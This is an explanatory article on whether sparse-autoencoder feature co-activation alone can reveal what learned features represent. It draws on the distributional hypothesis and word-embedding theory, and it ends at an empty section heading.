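# Can co-activation patterns alone reveal what a learned feature represents?

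## What is a learned feature, and what does its co-activation record contain?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate and much smaller network that breaks each list into a handful of learned features from a dictionary of thousands. Some features track things a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or citations in scientific papers.

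Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it fires. They have paid far less attention to co-activation, the pattern of which features fire together. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, observe that existing analyses describe features almost exclusively by their top-activating tokens or their decoder weights. How much co-activation alone could reveal depends on what a feature is and on what information remains when only the co-activation record is available.

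### From activations to features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer, small enough that the mechanism is easy to follow. Call the activation vector for one token $\mathbf{x}$. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns it into one number per feature:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

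The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, measures how well the remaining vector matches a template for each feature (the rows of $W_e$), adds a bias, and replaces every negative result with zero. A feature fires on a token when a positive number survives. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

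Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a fixed vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, so every active feature increases the loss, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The formula contains no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each, without specifying any concepts to look for.

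Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection built for Google's Gemma 2 models. These dictionaries have about 16,000 features per layer, of which close to 100 are active on an average token.

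A dictionary's design affects its co-activation record. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that in a top-k dictionary a newly active unit forces another one off. Some of the tendency of features not to activate together therefore comes from the fixed quota rather than the text. There is also no single correct dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two true features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

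Authors use different terms. Bolik and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the real concept the model works with. Peng and colleagues call the unit a "feature" and use "concept" for the characteristic it may track, which they describe in ordinary language. Peng and colleagues' terms are more convenient here because the question is whether a given feature tracks a given concept.

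### Why not read the neurons?

Reading a network's own neurons directly would make a second network unnecessary, but many neurons fire on things with no apparent connection. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few features are present at any one time, and that sparsity is also why an autoencoder might be able to separate them. In late 2026, two pieces of work argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this account implies. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative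 activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

### What a label normally rests on

Feature 3450 in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues carries the label "Arabic script", and they went to some trouble to earn it.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5.

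They then multiplied the decoder direction through the model's output weights. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score that shows whether the feature makes that token more or less likely to come next. Most scores were near zero. A small, separate cluster of much higher scores belonged to Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to build them.

Finally, Bricken and colleagues tested how the feature affects the model's output. They set the feature to zero throughout a passage, ran the rest of the model, and found that the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This independently supports the label, because the autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training.

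Researchers study few features this carefully. With thousands to label, they commonly give another language model some texts that activate a feature and some that do not, and ask it what the activating texts have in common. In either case, the evidence links a feature's number, such as 3450, to something outside the dictionary.

### What remains without inputs, directions or effects

Suppose someone receives only the firing record of a dictionary, which identifies features by number. They don't have the text, the encoder weights, the decoder directions or any way to run the model.

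In the notation of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), $Z$ is a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. If each entry is 1 where the feature fires and 0 where it does not, then the product $Z^\top Z$ gives, for every pair of features, the number of inputs on which both fire. Its diagonal gives the number of inputs on which each feature fires. These anonymous pairwise counts, together with the total number of inputs, are the least informative record worth considering. Even this record is large, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct pairs.

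The anonymous full record is $Z$ itself, with the rows in the order of the text. It contains information that the pairwise counts do not. If three features fire on four tokens in the patterns 110, 101, 011 and 000, where the digits stand for features one, two and three, then each feature fires twice and each pair fires together once. The patterns 111, 100, 010 and 001 give the same counts, but all three features fire together on one of these tokens, which never happens in the first case.

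The order in which features fire adds information. Bricken and colleagues describe assemblies in which one feature raises the probability of certain tokens, those tokens make another feature fire at the next step, and so on along the text. A count of shared tokens misses this sequence, but an ordered record contains both the link and its direction. It would also contain traces of position, since *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) identifies features that track how far a token lies from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Such a regular pattern might be visible without the text.

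If the text is attached to each row, anyone can look up what was on the page when feature 3450 fired. Only the pairwise counts and the anonymous full record therefore qualify as co-activation alone. It is easy to use more than these without noticing. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues represent each feature by a "token co-occurrence graph", but its nodes are tokens found near strong activations, so the method also uses the input text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use only co-activation to sort features into groups, but they check which types of document activate each group to say what it is about.

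Even with the text, researchers cannot always label a feature. Sun and colleagues report that many dictionaries contain dense features, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret from their activation patterns. They found a role for some of these features only by intervening on the model and observing how the uncertainty of its predictions changed.

### Counting joint firing

All the information in the pairwise counts for two features fits in a four-cell table. For example, feature A might fire on 200 of 10,000 tokens, feature B on 100, and both on 50.

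| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| A silent | 50 | 9,750 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If A and B were independent, chance would produce $200 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 2$ shared tokens. The actual number is 25 times as large. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought into the study of word association, is the logarithm of that ratio:

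$$\text{PMI}(A,B) = \log_2 \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = \log_2 25 \approx 4.64 \text{ bits}$$

Li and colleagues use other measures, all of which come from the same four cells. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Writing $m_{11}$ for the tokens where both fire, $m_{00}$ for those where neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ for those where only A or only B does, it is

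$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{200 \times 9{,}800 \times 100 \times 9{,}900}} = \frac{480{,}000}{1{,}392{,}982} \approx 0.34$$

with the four row and column totals under the root. Jaccard similarity divides the tokens that A and B share by the tokens on which at least one of them fires, which gives $50/250 = 0.20$.

The three numbers differ because they measure different things, as two more pairs from the same 10,000 tokens show. Features C and D are very rare, and each fires on two tokens, one of which they share. Features E and F are dense and unrelated. Each fires on half of all tokens, and they fire together exactly as often as expected by chance.

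| Pair | Firings of each | Shared | PMI (bits) | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 and 100 | 50 | 4.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 2 and 2 | 1 | 11.29 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| E and F | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

PMI measures surprise relative to chance, so it gives its highest scores to rare features, here because of a single token that could easily be an accident. Jaccard doesn't correct for chance, and it ranks E and F, which have no association, above A and B, which have a strong one. Phi corrects for chance, but unequal frequencies limit how high it can go. Even if A fired on all 100 of B's tokens, phi would be only 0.70 and Jaccard 0.50. This matters when a narrow feature fires only where a broader one does. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared tokens by the smaller of the two totals, would be 1 in that case. The share of tokens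 on which A and B agree is an even simpler measure, but it is 0.98 here almost entirely because of tokens on which both are inactive.

Researchers also have to choose how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Bolik and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Li and colleagues require a value above 1. The threshold matters because, for example, most of feature 3450's faintest activations are on text that is not Arabic. A low threshold includes these in the record, and converting activations to ones and zeros then makes them indistinguishable from stronger ones.

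The window in which co-activation is counted matters at least as much. Mohammad and Hirst write in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* that for words it can range from a few neighbouring words to an entire document. Li and colleagues cut documents into blocks of 256 tokens and count two features as co-occurring if both fire anywhere in the same block. The Arabic features of Bricken and colleagues show how the window can affect the result. Where the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, feature 3450 fires only on the last of them and feature 3399 on the first. Feature 3134 fires on the prefix "al-" in places where 3450 stays silent. These features look nearly unrelated or even mutually exclusive when compared token by token, but they would often co-occur in blocks of 256.

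With 256-token windows, the 10,000 tokens in the example make only 39 full blocks, which leaves far fewer chances to tell a real association from luck. Frequent features can also appear in most blocks. One that fired on a random 1% of tokens would appear in about 92% of blocks, and so seem to accompany nearly every other feature. Real features tend to cluster in particular passages, which reduces the problem, though hardly for dense features. Roughly, one-token windows capture what the model represents at the same moment, while 256-token windows capture what belongs to the same stretch of text.

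### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim for co-activation is that it groups features by subject. This claim would be true if features 3450, 3399 and 3134 were in one group and the features for computer code in another, even if nobody could tell from the record which subject each group covered.

A stronger claim is that co-activation shows how features within a group relate to one another. For example, it might show that one feature is a narrower version of another, or that seven features form a repeating cycle like the days of the week. A method could sort features by subject very well and still get all of these relationships wrong.

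The strongest claim is about identity, meaning which concept each feature represents. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Hebrew script as well as the one for Arabic. To establish identity from co-activation alone, an analyst would have to tell from the anonymous record which of the two is which. The analyst could place both among the features for scripts and correctly describe how each relates to its neighbours, but still mistake one for the other.

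## Does the distributional hypothesis carry over from words to features?

Long before sparse autoencoders existed, linguists asked how much of a word's meaning is contained in counts of the words that occur near it. Their work rests on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Anyone who infers that two features represent related concepts because they fire alongside the same other features is applying that hypothesis to features. Whether the inference is sound depends on which version of the hypothesis one adopts and how closely features resemble words.

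### What Harris and Firth claimed

Zellig Harris wanted to describe a language purely by how its elements combine. In *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951) he defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, where an environment consists of the neighbouring elements in an utterance. The definition looks circular because the neighbours need identifying too. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) quotes Harris's solution, which was to work out all the elements at once, each relative to the others. Someone with only an anonymous co-activation record faces much the same problem, because the neighbours of feature 3450 are also identified only by number.

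Harris extended the idea to meaning in a 1954 article, *Distributional Structure*. He argued that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, their distributions will often differ more too, and concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics*). In his example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are synonyms because they share almost all their environments, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Lenci and Sahlgren point out that Harris never stated the distributional hypothesis itself, and he knew of exceptions to the correlation. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, cite his remark that someone can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after meeting an East European.

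The hypothesis's usual slogan comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". He was discussing the word "ass", which often turns up in phrases like "you silly ass". Firth called this habitual company collocation, and he claimed only that it supplies one of a word's meanings. On the same page he warned against confusing collocation with context, which for him also included the people speaking, the objects around them and the effect of their words. Collocation can still distinguish "cows" from "tigresses", because people talk about milking cows. Firth also thought that "Monday" and "Friday" have different typical collocations in English from the corresponding words in Chinese or Hebrew, even though they name the same days.

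Brunila and LaViolette compare Harris's and Firth's texts with the way language-processing researchers now cite them. They find two theories that diverge in many ways, although textbooks routinely cite both men in support of one. Harris treated language as a self-contained system, while Firth started from the social situation and came to regard distribution as useful but inadequate as the main principle of a theory. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, still merges the two, crediting the hypothesis to Harris and presenting Firth's slogan as an apt summary of it. Harris's theory applies better to features, because a co-activation record contains nothing like Firth's social situation.

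Even Harris needed information from outside the text. He relied on native speakers' ability to tell sound segments apart to establish which stretches of speech count as repetitions of the same element. In a feature dictionary, the encoder fills this role by determining which tokens count as firings of a given feature.

### Weak and strong versions

Lenci distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, a word's meaning is a hidden cause of its distribution because it limits the contexts in which people can use the word. An analyst can therefore infer some aspects of the meaning from the contexts. This version requires only a correlation between meaning and distribution, and it leaves open what meaning is.

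In the strong version of the hypothesis, a word's distribution helps to create its meaning. A person forms a mental representation of a word by encountering it repeatedly in different contexts, so those contexts partly explain what the word means to that person. Lenci doesn't claim that they explain all of it, and he notes that someone could read many pages about aardvarks without learning to recognise one in a zoo.

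Some structuralists went further and treated distribution as all there is to linguistic meaning. In 1950, Martin Joos, whom Lenci and Sahlgren quote, defined the linguist's meaning of a morpheme as the set of conditional probabilities of its occurring with all other morphemes. In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) argues that distributional representations are complete accounts of meaning on structuralist assumptions, because structuralism recognises only relations between words as meanings. He acknowledges that this covers only meanings in the text, not those in people's heads or in the world.

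Sahlgren uses an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure that shows how much the restriction leaves out. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can refer to the same animals, but they occupy different places in their languages because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. A label such as "Arabic script" is more like a word's reference than its place in a language, because it tells us what activates the feature.

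### Occurring together and replacing one another

Sahlgren's main contribution is to separate two meanings of "similar contexts". Words have a syntagmatic relation if they occur together, like "wolf" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry". They have a paradigmatic relation if one can replace the other, as "thirsty" can replace "hungry" in that sentence. Paradigmatically related words share neighbours even if they never occur together.

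The two relations give different results. Sahlgren built both kinds of model from the same ten million words of English school texts and looked up "knife" in each. The syntagmatic model, which used sections of about 150 words, returned "cut", "blade" and "spoon", along with "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife is important. The paradigmatic model, which used two words on either side, returned "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "spoon", the only word in both lists.

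Sahlgren's models start from two tables, and both have close counterparts for features. The first table has a row for each word and a column for each document, so words with similar rows occur in the same documents. Its counterpart is $Z^\top$, which has a row for each feature. Comparing two of these rows measures first-order association, which is how often the two features fire together compared with chance. The second table counts how often each word occurs near each other word, so words with similar rows have similar neighbours. Its counterpart is $Z^\top Z$, and comparing two of its rows measures second-order similarity, which is the extent to which two features fire with the same other features.

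Suppose a dictionary has one feature for the word "Monday" and another for "Tuesday". No token is both words, so the two features never fire on the same token, and their PMI is minus infinity. Each feature's PMI with three other features might be as follows:

| | Feature 17 | Feature 402 | Feature 958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "Tuesday" | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The cosine of the angle between the two rows measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning that the numbers are in the same proportions:

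$$\cos = \frac{2.0 \times 1.8 + 1.5 \times 1.6 + 1.0 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{7.25}\,\sqrt{6.61}} = \frac{6.9}{6.923} \approx 0.997$$

The two features are almost identical by second-order similarity, even though their first-order association is about as low as it can be. A feature for computer code with the values 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 would have a cosine of only 0.49 with "Monday". Three neighbours are too few to rule out coincidence, but a real dictionary has thousands.

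*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes features in sparse autoencoders that each cover part of a continuous range of values and rarely fire together. A method that grouped features only by whether they fire on the same token would tend to separate them.

As with the Arabic features, the result also depends on the window. "Monday" and "Tuesday" often share a paragraph, so a longer window can make a purely paradigmatic relation syntagmatic as well. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) records which features are present in each sentence of a textbook, then combines the sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters and counts co-occurrence at each level.

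### Why opposites look alike

Sahlgren acknowledges that simple distributional models cannot distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because antonyms also share many neighbours. "Good" and "bad", for example, both occur before "news". The calculation above has the same limitation. If the two features represented "hot" and "cold" instead of "Monday" and "Tuesday", and the other three represented weather, drinks and baths, the cosine could still be 0.997. High second-order similarity is therefore compatible with two features representing alternatives in a series (Monday and Tuesday), opposites (hot and cold) or synonyms ("oculist" and "eye-doctor").

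Lenci uses "car", "vehicle" and "van" to show that words with similar distributions can support different inferences. If John drives a car, he drives a vehicle, but the reverse doesn't follow, and neither statement tells us whether he drives a van. A distance between vectors cannot capture these differences, partly because the distance from "car" to "vehicle" is the same as the distance from "vehicle" to "car".

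Pairwise counts contain some information that the cosine discards. Suppose one feature fires on 1,000 tokens and another fires on only 100 of those. The first fires whenever the second does, but the second fires on only a tenth of the first's tokens. This asymmetry suggests that the first feature is more general, although absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broad one on some tokens, can hide it. The asymmetry doesn't help with opposites or days of the week, because the two features in such a pair exclude each other.

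Sahlgren defends this broad notion of similarity as psychologically real. People judge quickly and easily how similar two words are without asking what kind of similarity is meant, and several studies found that they largely agree. This is a reasonable defence of grouping features by subject. It does not support the stronger claim that co-activation shows how features relate to one another, because a method that cannot separate opposites from synonyms misses a basic relationship.

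### How features differ from words

Words are public symbols. A speaker chooses "thirsty" over "hungry" to tell someone something, and this works because both people know the convention. Harris himself regarded language as public and socially transmissible. The words that appear around a word are therefore evidence of how people use it. Feature 3450, by contrast, fires automatically on any input that produces a high enough activation, without anyone choosing it. The features that fire alongside it are evidence of what tends to be present in the same inputs, and of how the model and the dictionary represent that content.

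This difference reverses Lenci's aardvark problem, in which a word's distribution can be rich without enabling anyone to recognise what the word refers to. All a feature does is detect something, but the co-activation record leaves out what it detects. Readers can also learn from the neighbours of "knife" because they already know what "cut" and "blade" mean, whereas an anonymous record identifies neighbouring features only by number.

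Features also lack syntax. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and Lenci notes that a model that only adds up word vectors cannot distinguish them. The features that fire on one token likewise form a set with no order or grammatical roles. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". If a standard autoencoder represents the company with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, their joint firing looks the same as it would if stars and coffee merely happened to come up together. Harris's later work avoided this problem for words by describing their environments through grammatical dependencies.

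Grouping features by subject may lose little from the absence of syntax, since many successful word models also ignore it. The evidence Sahlgren reviews for adding syntax is mixed, and in one of his own experiments, labelling words with their parts of speech lowered performance at every window size except the smallest. The loss is more serious for anyone trying to recover what a combination of features means. Bolik and colleagues found that features combined in a simple additive way in a toy model with synthetic inputs. But when they made controlled changes to the meaning of natural text, the changes in which features were active did not match the changes in meaning as people understand them.

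The largest difference comes from training, where the pressure to use few features affects which ones fire together. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that both common ways of enforcing sparsity can favour merging related features over keeping them separate. Suppose an activation vector has components of size 3 and 4 along the directions of two features, which are at right angles. If both features fire, the sparsity penalty is proportional to $3 + 4 = 7$. A single feature pointing along the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. In a top-k dictionary, the merged feature uses one of the $K$ places instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces absorption to the same incentive. *From Flat to Hierarchical* adds that the standard encoder, which selects all features in one step, favours features that are uncorrelated with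 one another.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) shows that changing the training objective changes co-firing even when the model, the data and the number of active features stay the same. Levinson trained two dictionaries of 20,480 features on GPT-2 large, one with an extra penalty on features whose decoder directions could be rebuilt from a small shared set of directions. The average absolute phi coefficient between features was 7.5% lower in the penalized dictionary. Some features had also split. For example, the ordinary dictionary had one feature for the word "too", while the penalized one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too".

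The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Levinson's ordinary dictionary had an average phi of 0.00227, but four others trained independently in the same way averaged about 0.00215. If these figures are comparable, the reduction relative to those four is closer to 2%, which is still several times the variation between runs. Both estimates of the reduction probably understate the influence of training in general, because every dictionary in the comparison had the same limit on active features.

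The sparsity penalty discourages redundant features from firing together, much as speakers rarely use both "oculist" and "eye-doctor" in one sentence. But the speakers' habit is part of the language linguists study, whereas the penalty is part of the method used to learn the features. If training splits one concept between two redundant features, the kind of pair an analyst would most like to identify, they may rarely fire together and still share most of their neighbours. "Monday" and "Tuesday" show the same pattern, as do "hot" and "cold". Second-order similarity, which compares features by their neighbours, is probably the more robust guide to related features because it doesn't require them to fire together, but it cannot distinguish a split concept from a pair of alternatives.

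### The version that survives

The weak hypothesis carries over from words to features. It requires only a reliable correlation between what features represent and which features they fire with, and the inputs create one. A passage about a meeting next Monday activates features for dates, meetings and days of the week because all three concepts are present. The training objective and the choice of window can distort this correlation, so its strength has to be measured for each dictionary. Bolik and colleagues measured the similarity of inputs by the overlap between their sets of active features, and the results partly matched human conceptual structure, though less well than cosine similarity did. This supports the weak hypothesis only indirectly, because they compared inputs and the hypothesis requires comparing features.

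The strong hypothesis carries over much less well. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, a feature's activation on a given input depends only on the activation vector and the feature's own weights. If every other feature were deleted from the trained dictionary, feature 3450 would still fire on the same Arabic text, so co-activation with them cannot be what makes it a feature for Arabic. The other features did influence it during training, since they all contributed to the same reconstruction, and in a top-k dictionary they can still keep it from firing. These influences affect when the feature fires, but they don't make its co-activation statistics its meaning.

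The success of language models does not show that the strong version of the distributional hypothesis holds for features. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats the hypothesis as something to test and counts that success as a partial vindication. But the models learned from the distribution of words in text. Feature co-activation is a different distribution, which researchers compute afterwards from a dictionary that the model never used.

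Under the weak distributional hypothesis, an analyst can infer that two features with similar co-activation profiles probably represent related concepts, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that a profile determines which concept a feature represents. A structuralist could define a feature's meaning as its place in the co-activation network, much as Joos did for morphemes. Co-activation would then determine meaning completely, but only by definition, and the analyst would be no closer to knowing which of two features responds to Arabic and which to Hebrew.

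## What do pairwise counts determine?

Under the weak distributional hypothesis, co-activation correlates with what features represent. Research on word embeddings describes more exactly what a table of pair counts contains. A word embedding is a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, that an algorithm assigns to a word based on a large body of text. Since 2014, several groups have shown that popular embedding algorithms compress a table of how often words occur near one another. The table determines how the vectors lie relative to one another, but not their overall orientation. The mathematics does not require the items to be words, so it also applies to $Z^\top Z$, the table of how often features fire together.

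### What skip-gram computes

The best-known embedding program is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. In its skip-gram version with negative sampling, every word has two vectors, $\mathbf{w}$ for when it is in focus and $\mathbf{c}$ for when it is in another word's context. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program makes $k$ fake pairs by drawing context words at random according to their frequency. It adjusts the vectors so that $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$ is high for real pairs and low for fake ones, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The inner product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.

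Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products are optimal. Let $n_{wc}$ be the number of times a pair occurs in the text, $n_w$ and $n_c$ the total number of pairs that contain each word, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Writing $x$ for $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, the part of the objective that involves this pair is

$$\ell(x) = n_{wc}\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{n_w n_c}{N}\log\sigma(-x)$$

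The left-hand term grows as the program recognises real pairs, and the right-hand term grows as it rejects fake ones. At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

$$n_{wc}\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{n_w n_c}{N}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the solution is

$$x = \log\frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w n_c} - \log k = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

with natural logarithms in place of the base-2 ones used earlier. Suppose two items occur together 50 times where chance would produce 2, like features A and B in the earlier example. With $k = 5$, the program sees 50 real pairs and about 10 fake ones. The odds that such a pair is real are 5 to 1, and the optimal inner product is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

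For features, $n_w$ counts pairs rather than firings, so a feature that fires on tokens where many other features are active has a larger total than its firing rate suggests. In a top-k dictionary, where every token has the same number $K$ of active features, counting pairs instead of firings changes every PMI by the same small constant, $\log\frac{K}{K-1}$.

The derivation assumes that each inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. Levy and Goldberg's table, built from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, had 189,533 rows, while their longest word2vec vectors had 1,000 dimensions. With so few dimensions, the inner products can't all take their best values, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

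Pairs that never occur cause another difficulty, because their PMI is minus infinity. A common remedy replaces every negative PMI with zero. Levy and Goldberg justify this by noting that people easily connect "Canada" with "snow" but struggle to think of negative associations such as "Canada" and "desert". For features, the remedy could discard useful information, because it gives two features that exclude each other, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", the same score as two unrelated features.

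A better fit to the table doesn't always give better embeddings. With $k = 1$, the shifted PMI table, used directly with its negative values set to zero, came within 0.0001% of the optimum, while word2vec with 1,000 dimensions missed it by 7.4%. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the best word2vec setting got 63% right, compared with 47% for the best version of the table. On a mixed set of analogies, the table was slightly ahead, at 66% against 62%. Compression therefore seems to help on some tasks, even though it loses detail.

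### What compression keeps

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, explain why short vectors can approximate PMI by modelling how text comes about. They imagine a "discourse vector" $\mathbf{c}_t$ that represents what the text is about at step $t$ and drifts slowly and randomly. Each word has a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}_w$, and the text produces words that match the current topic more often:

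$$P(w \mid \mathbf{c}_t) \propto \exp(\mathbf{c}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_w)$$

Two neighbouring words come from almost the same discourse vector, so the probability of seeing both depends on the average of $\exp\big(\mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_w+\mathbf{v}_{w'})\big)$ over all topics. If topics are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, that average is close to $\exp\big(\|\mathbf{v}_w+\mathbf{v}_{w'}\|^2/2d\big)$. The probability of a single word involves $\exp\big(\|\mathbf{v}_w\|^2/2d\big)$ in the same way. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves

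$$\text{PMI}(w,w') \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{v}_w+\mathbf{v}_{w'}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{v}_w\|^2 - \|\mathbf{v}_{w'}\|^2}{2d} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_{w'}}{d}$$

This is a mathematical version of Lenci's weak hypothesis, with the discourse vector as the hidden cause.

The proof requires the word vectors to be isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction overall. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, Arora and colleagues found that a quantity that isotropy should keep constant mostly stayed within 10% of its average. But vectors trained to match PMI had an average weighted error of 17%. Arora and colleagues argue that analogies still work despite this error because each vector has to fit tens of thousands of relationships with only a few hundred numbers, which averages out much of the noise.

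In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that perfect isotropy would make every dimension equally important, whereas the real PMI table has a few very strong dimensions and many weak ones. The strong dimensions also have recognisable meanings, which a theory without preferred directions can't explain.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, work out which dimensions the compression keeps. They replace the word2vec objective with a simpler approximation that is accurate for small inner products, an approach that *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had also taken. If real and fake pairs receive equal weights, the target is no longer PMI but a normalised co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$ with entries

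$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair and $P_iP_j$ is what independence would predict. Each entry is the excess over chance, divided by the average of the observed and predicted probabilities. It stays close to PMI for associations near chance but never goes beyond −2 or 2:

| Observed ÷ expected | PMI (natural log) | $M^\star$ |
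|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 3.22 | 1.85 |

Features that never fire together therefore get a strongly negative but finite entry, which preserves the difference between exclusion and independence.

Linear algebra breaks a symmetric matrix like $M^\star$ into a sum of layers called eigenmodes. In each layer every word has a score, and each pair of words receives the product of its two scores times the strength of the layer, its eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and an added constant, their objective equals the squared difference between $M^\star$ and $WW^\top$, where $W$ has one row per word. The best $d$-dimensional embedding is therefore

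$$W = V_d\,\Lambda_d^{1/2}\,U$$

where $V_d$ contains the scores for the $d$ strongest layers, $\Lambda_d$ contains their eigenvalues and $U$ is any rotation or reflection. More dimensions add weaker layers without changing the earlier ones.

The theorem holds for the approximate objective when each word has one vector instead of two, the pairs are weighted in a particular way, and none of the eigenvalues kept is negative. Whether it also describes word2vec has to be tested by experiment. On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies and direct factorisation of $M^\star$ solved 66.3%. Factorising PMI with its negative values set to zero solved 50.6%. Factorising ordinary PMI solved only 8.4%, because the factorisation used most of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together.

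The strongest layers of $M^\star$ correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first are personal names such as "Jones" and "David", those closest to the second include "government" and "council", and those closest to the third include "bay", "adjacent" and "located". By the hundredth layer, the closest words have no obvious theme. This supports the claim that pairwise counts sort items by subject, at least for words. But Karkada and colleagues identified the topics by reading the words, which isn't possible with an anonymous record.

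### Axes without names

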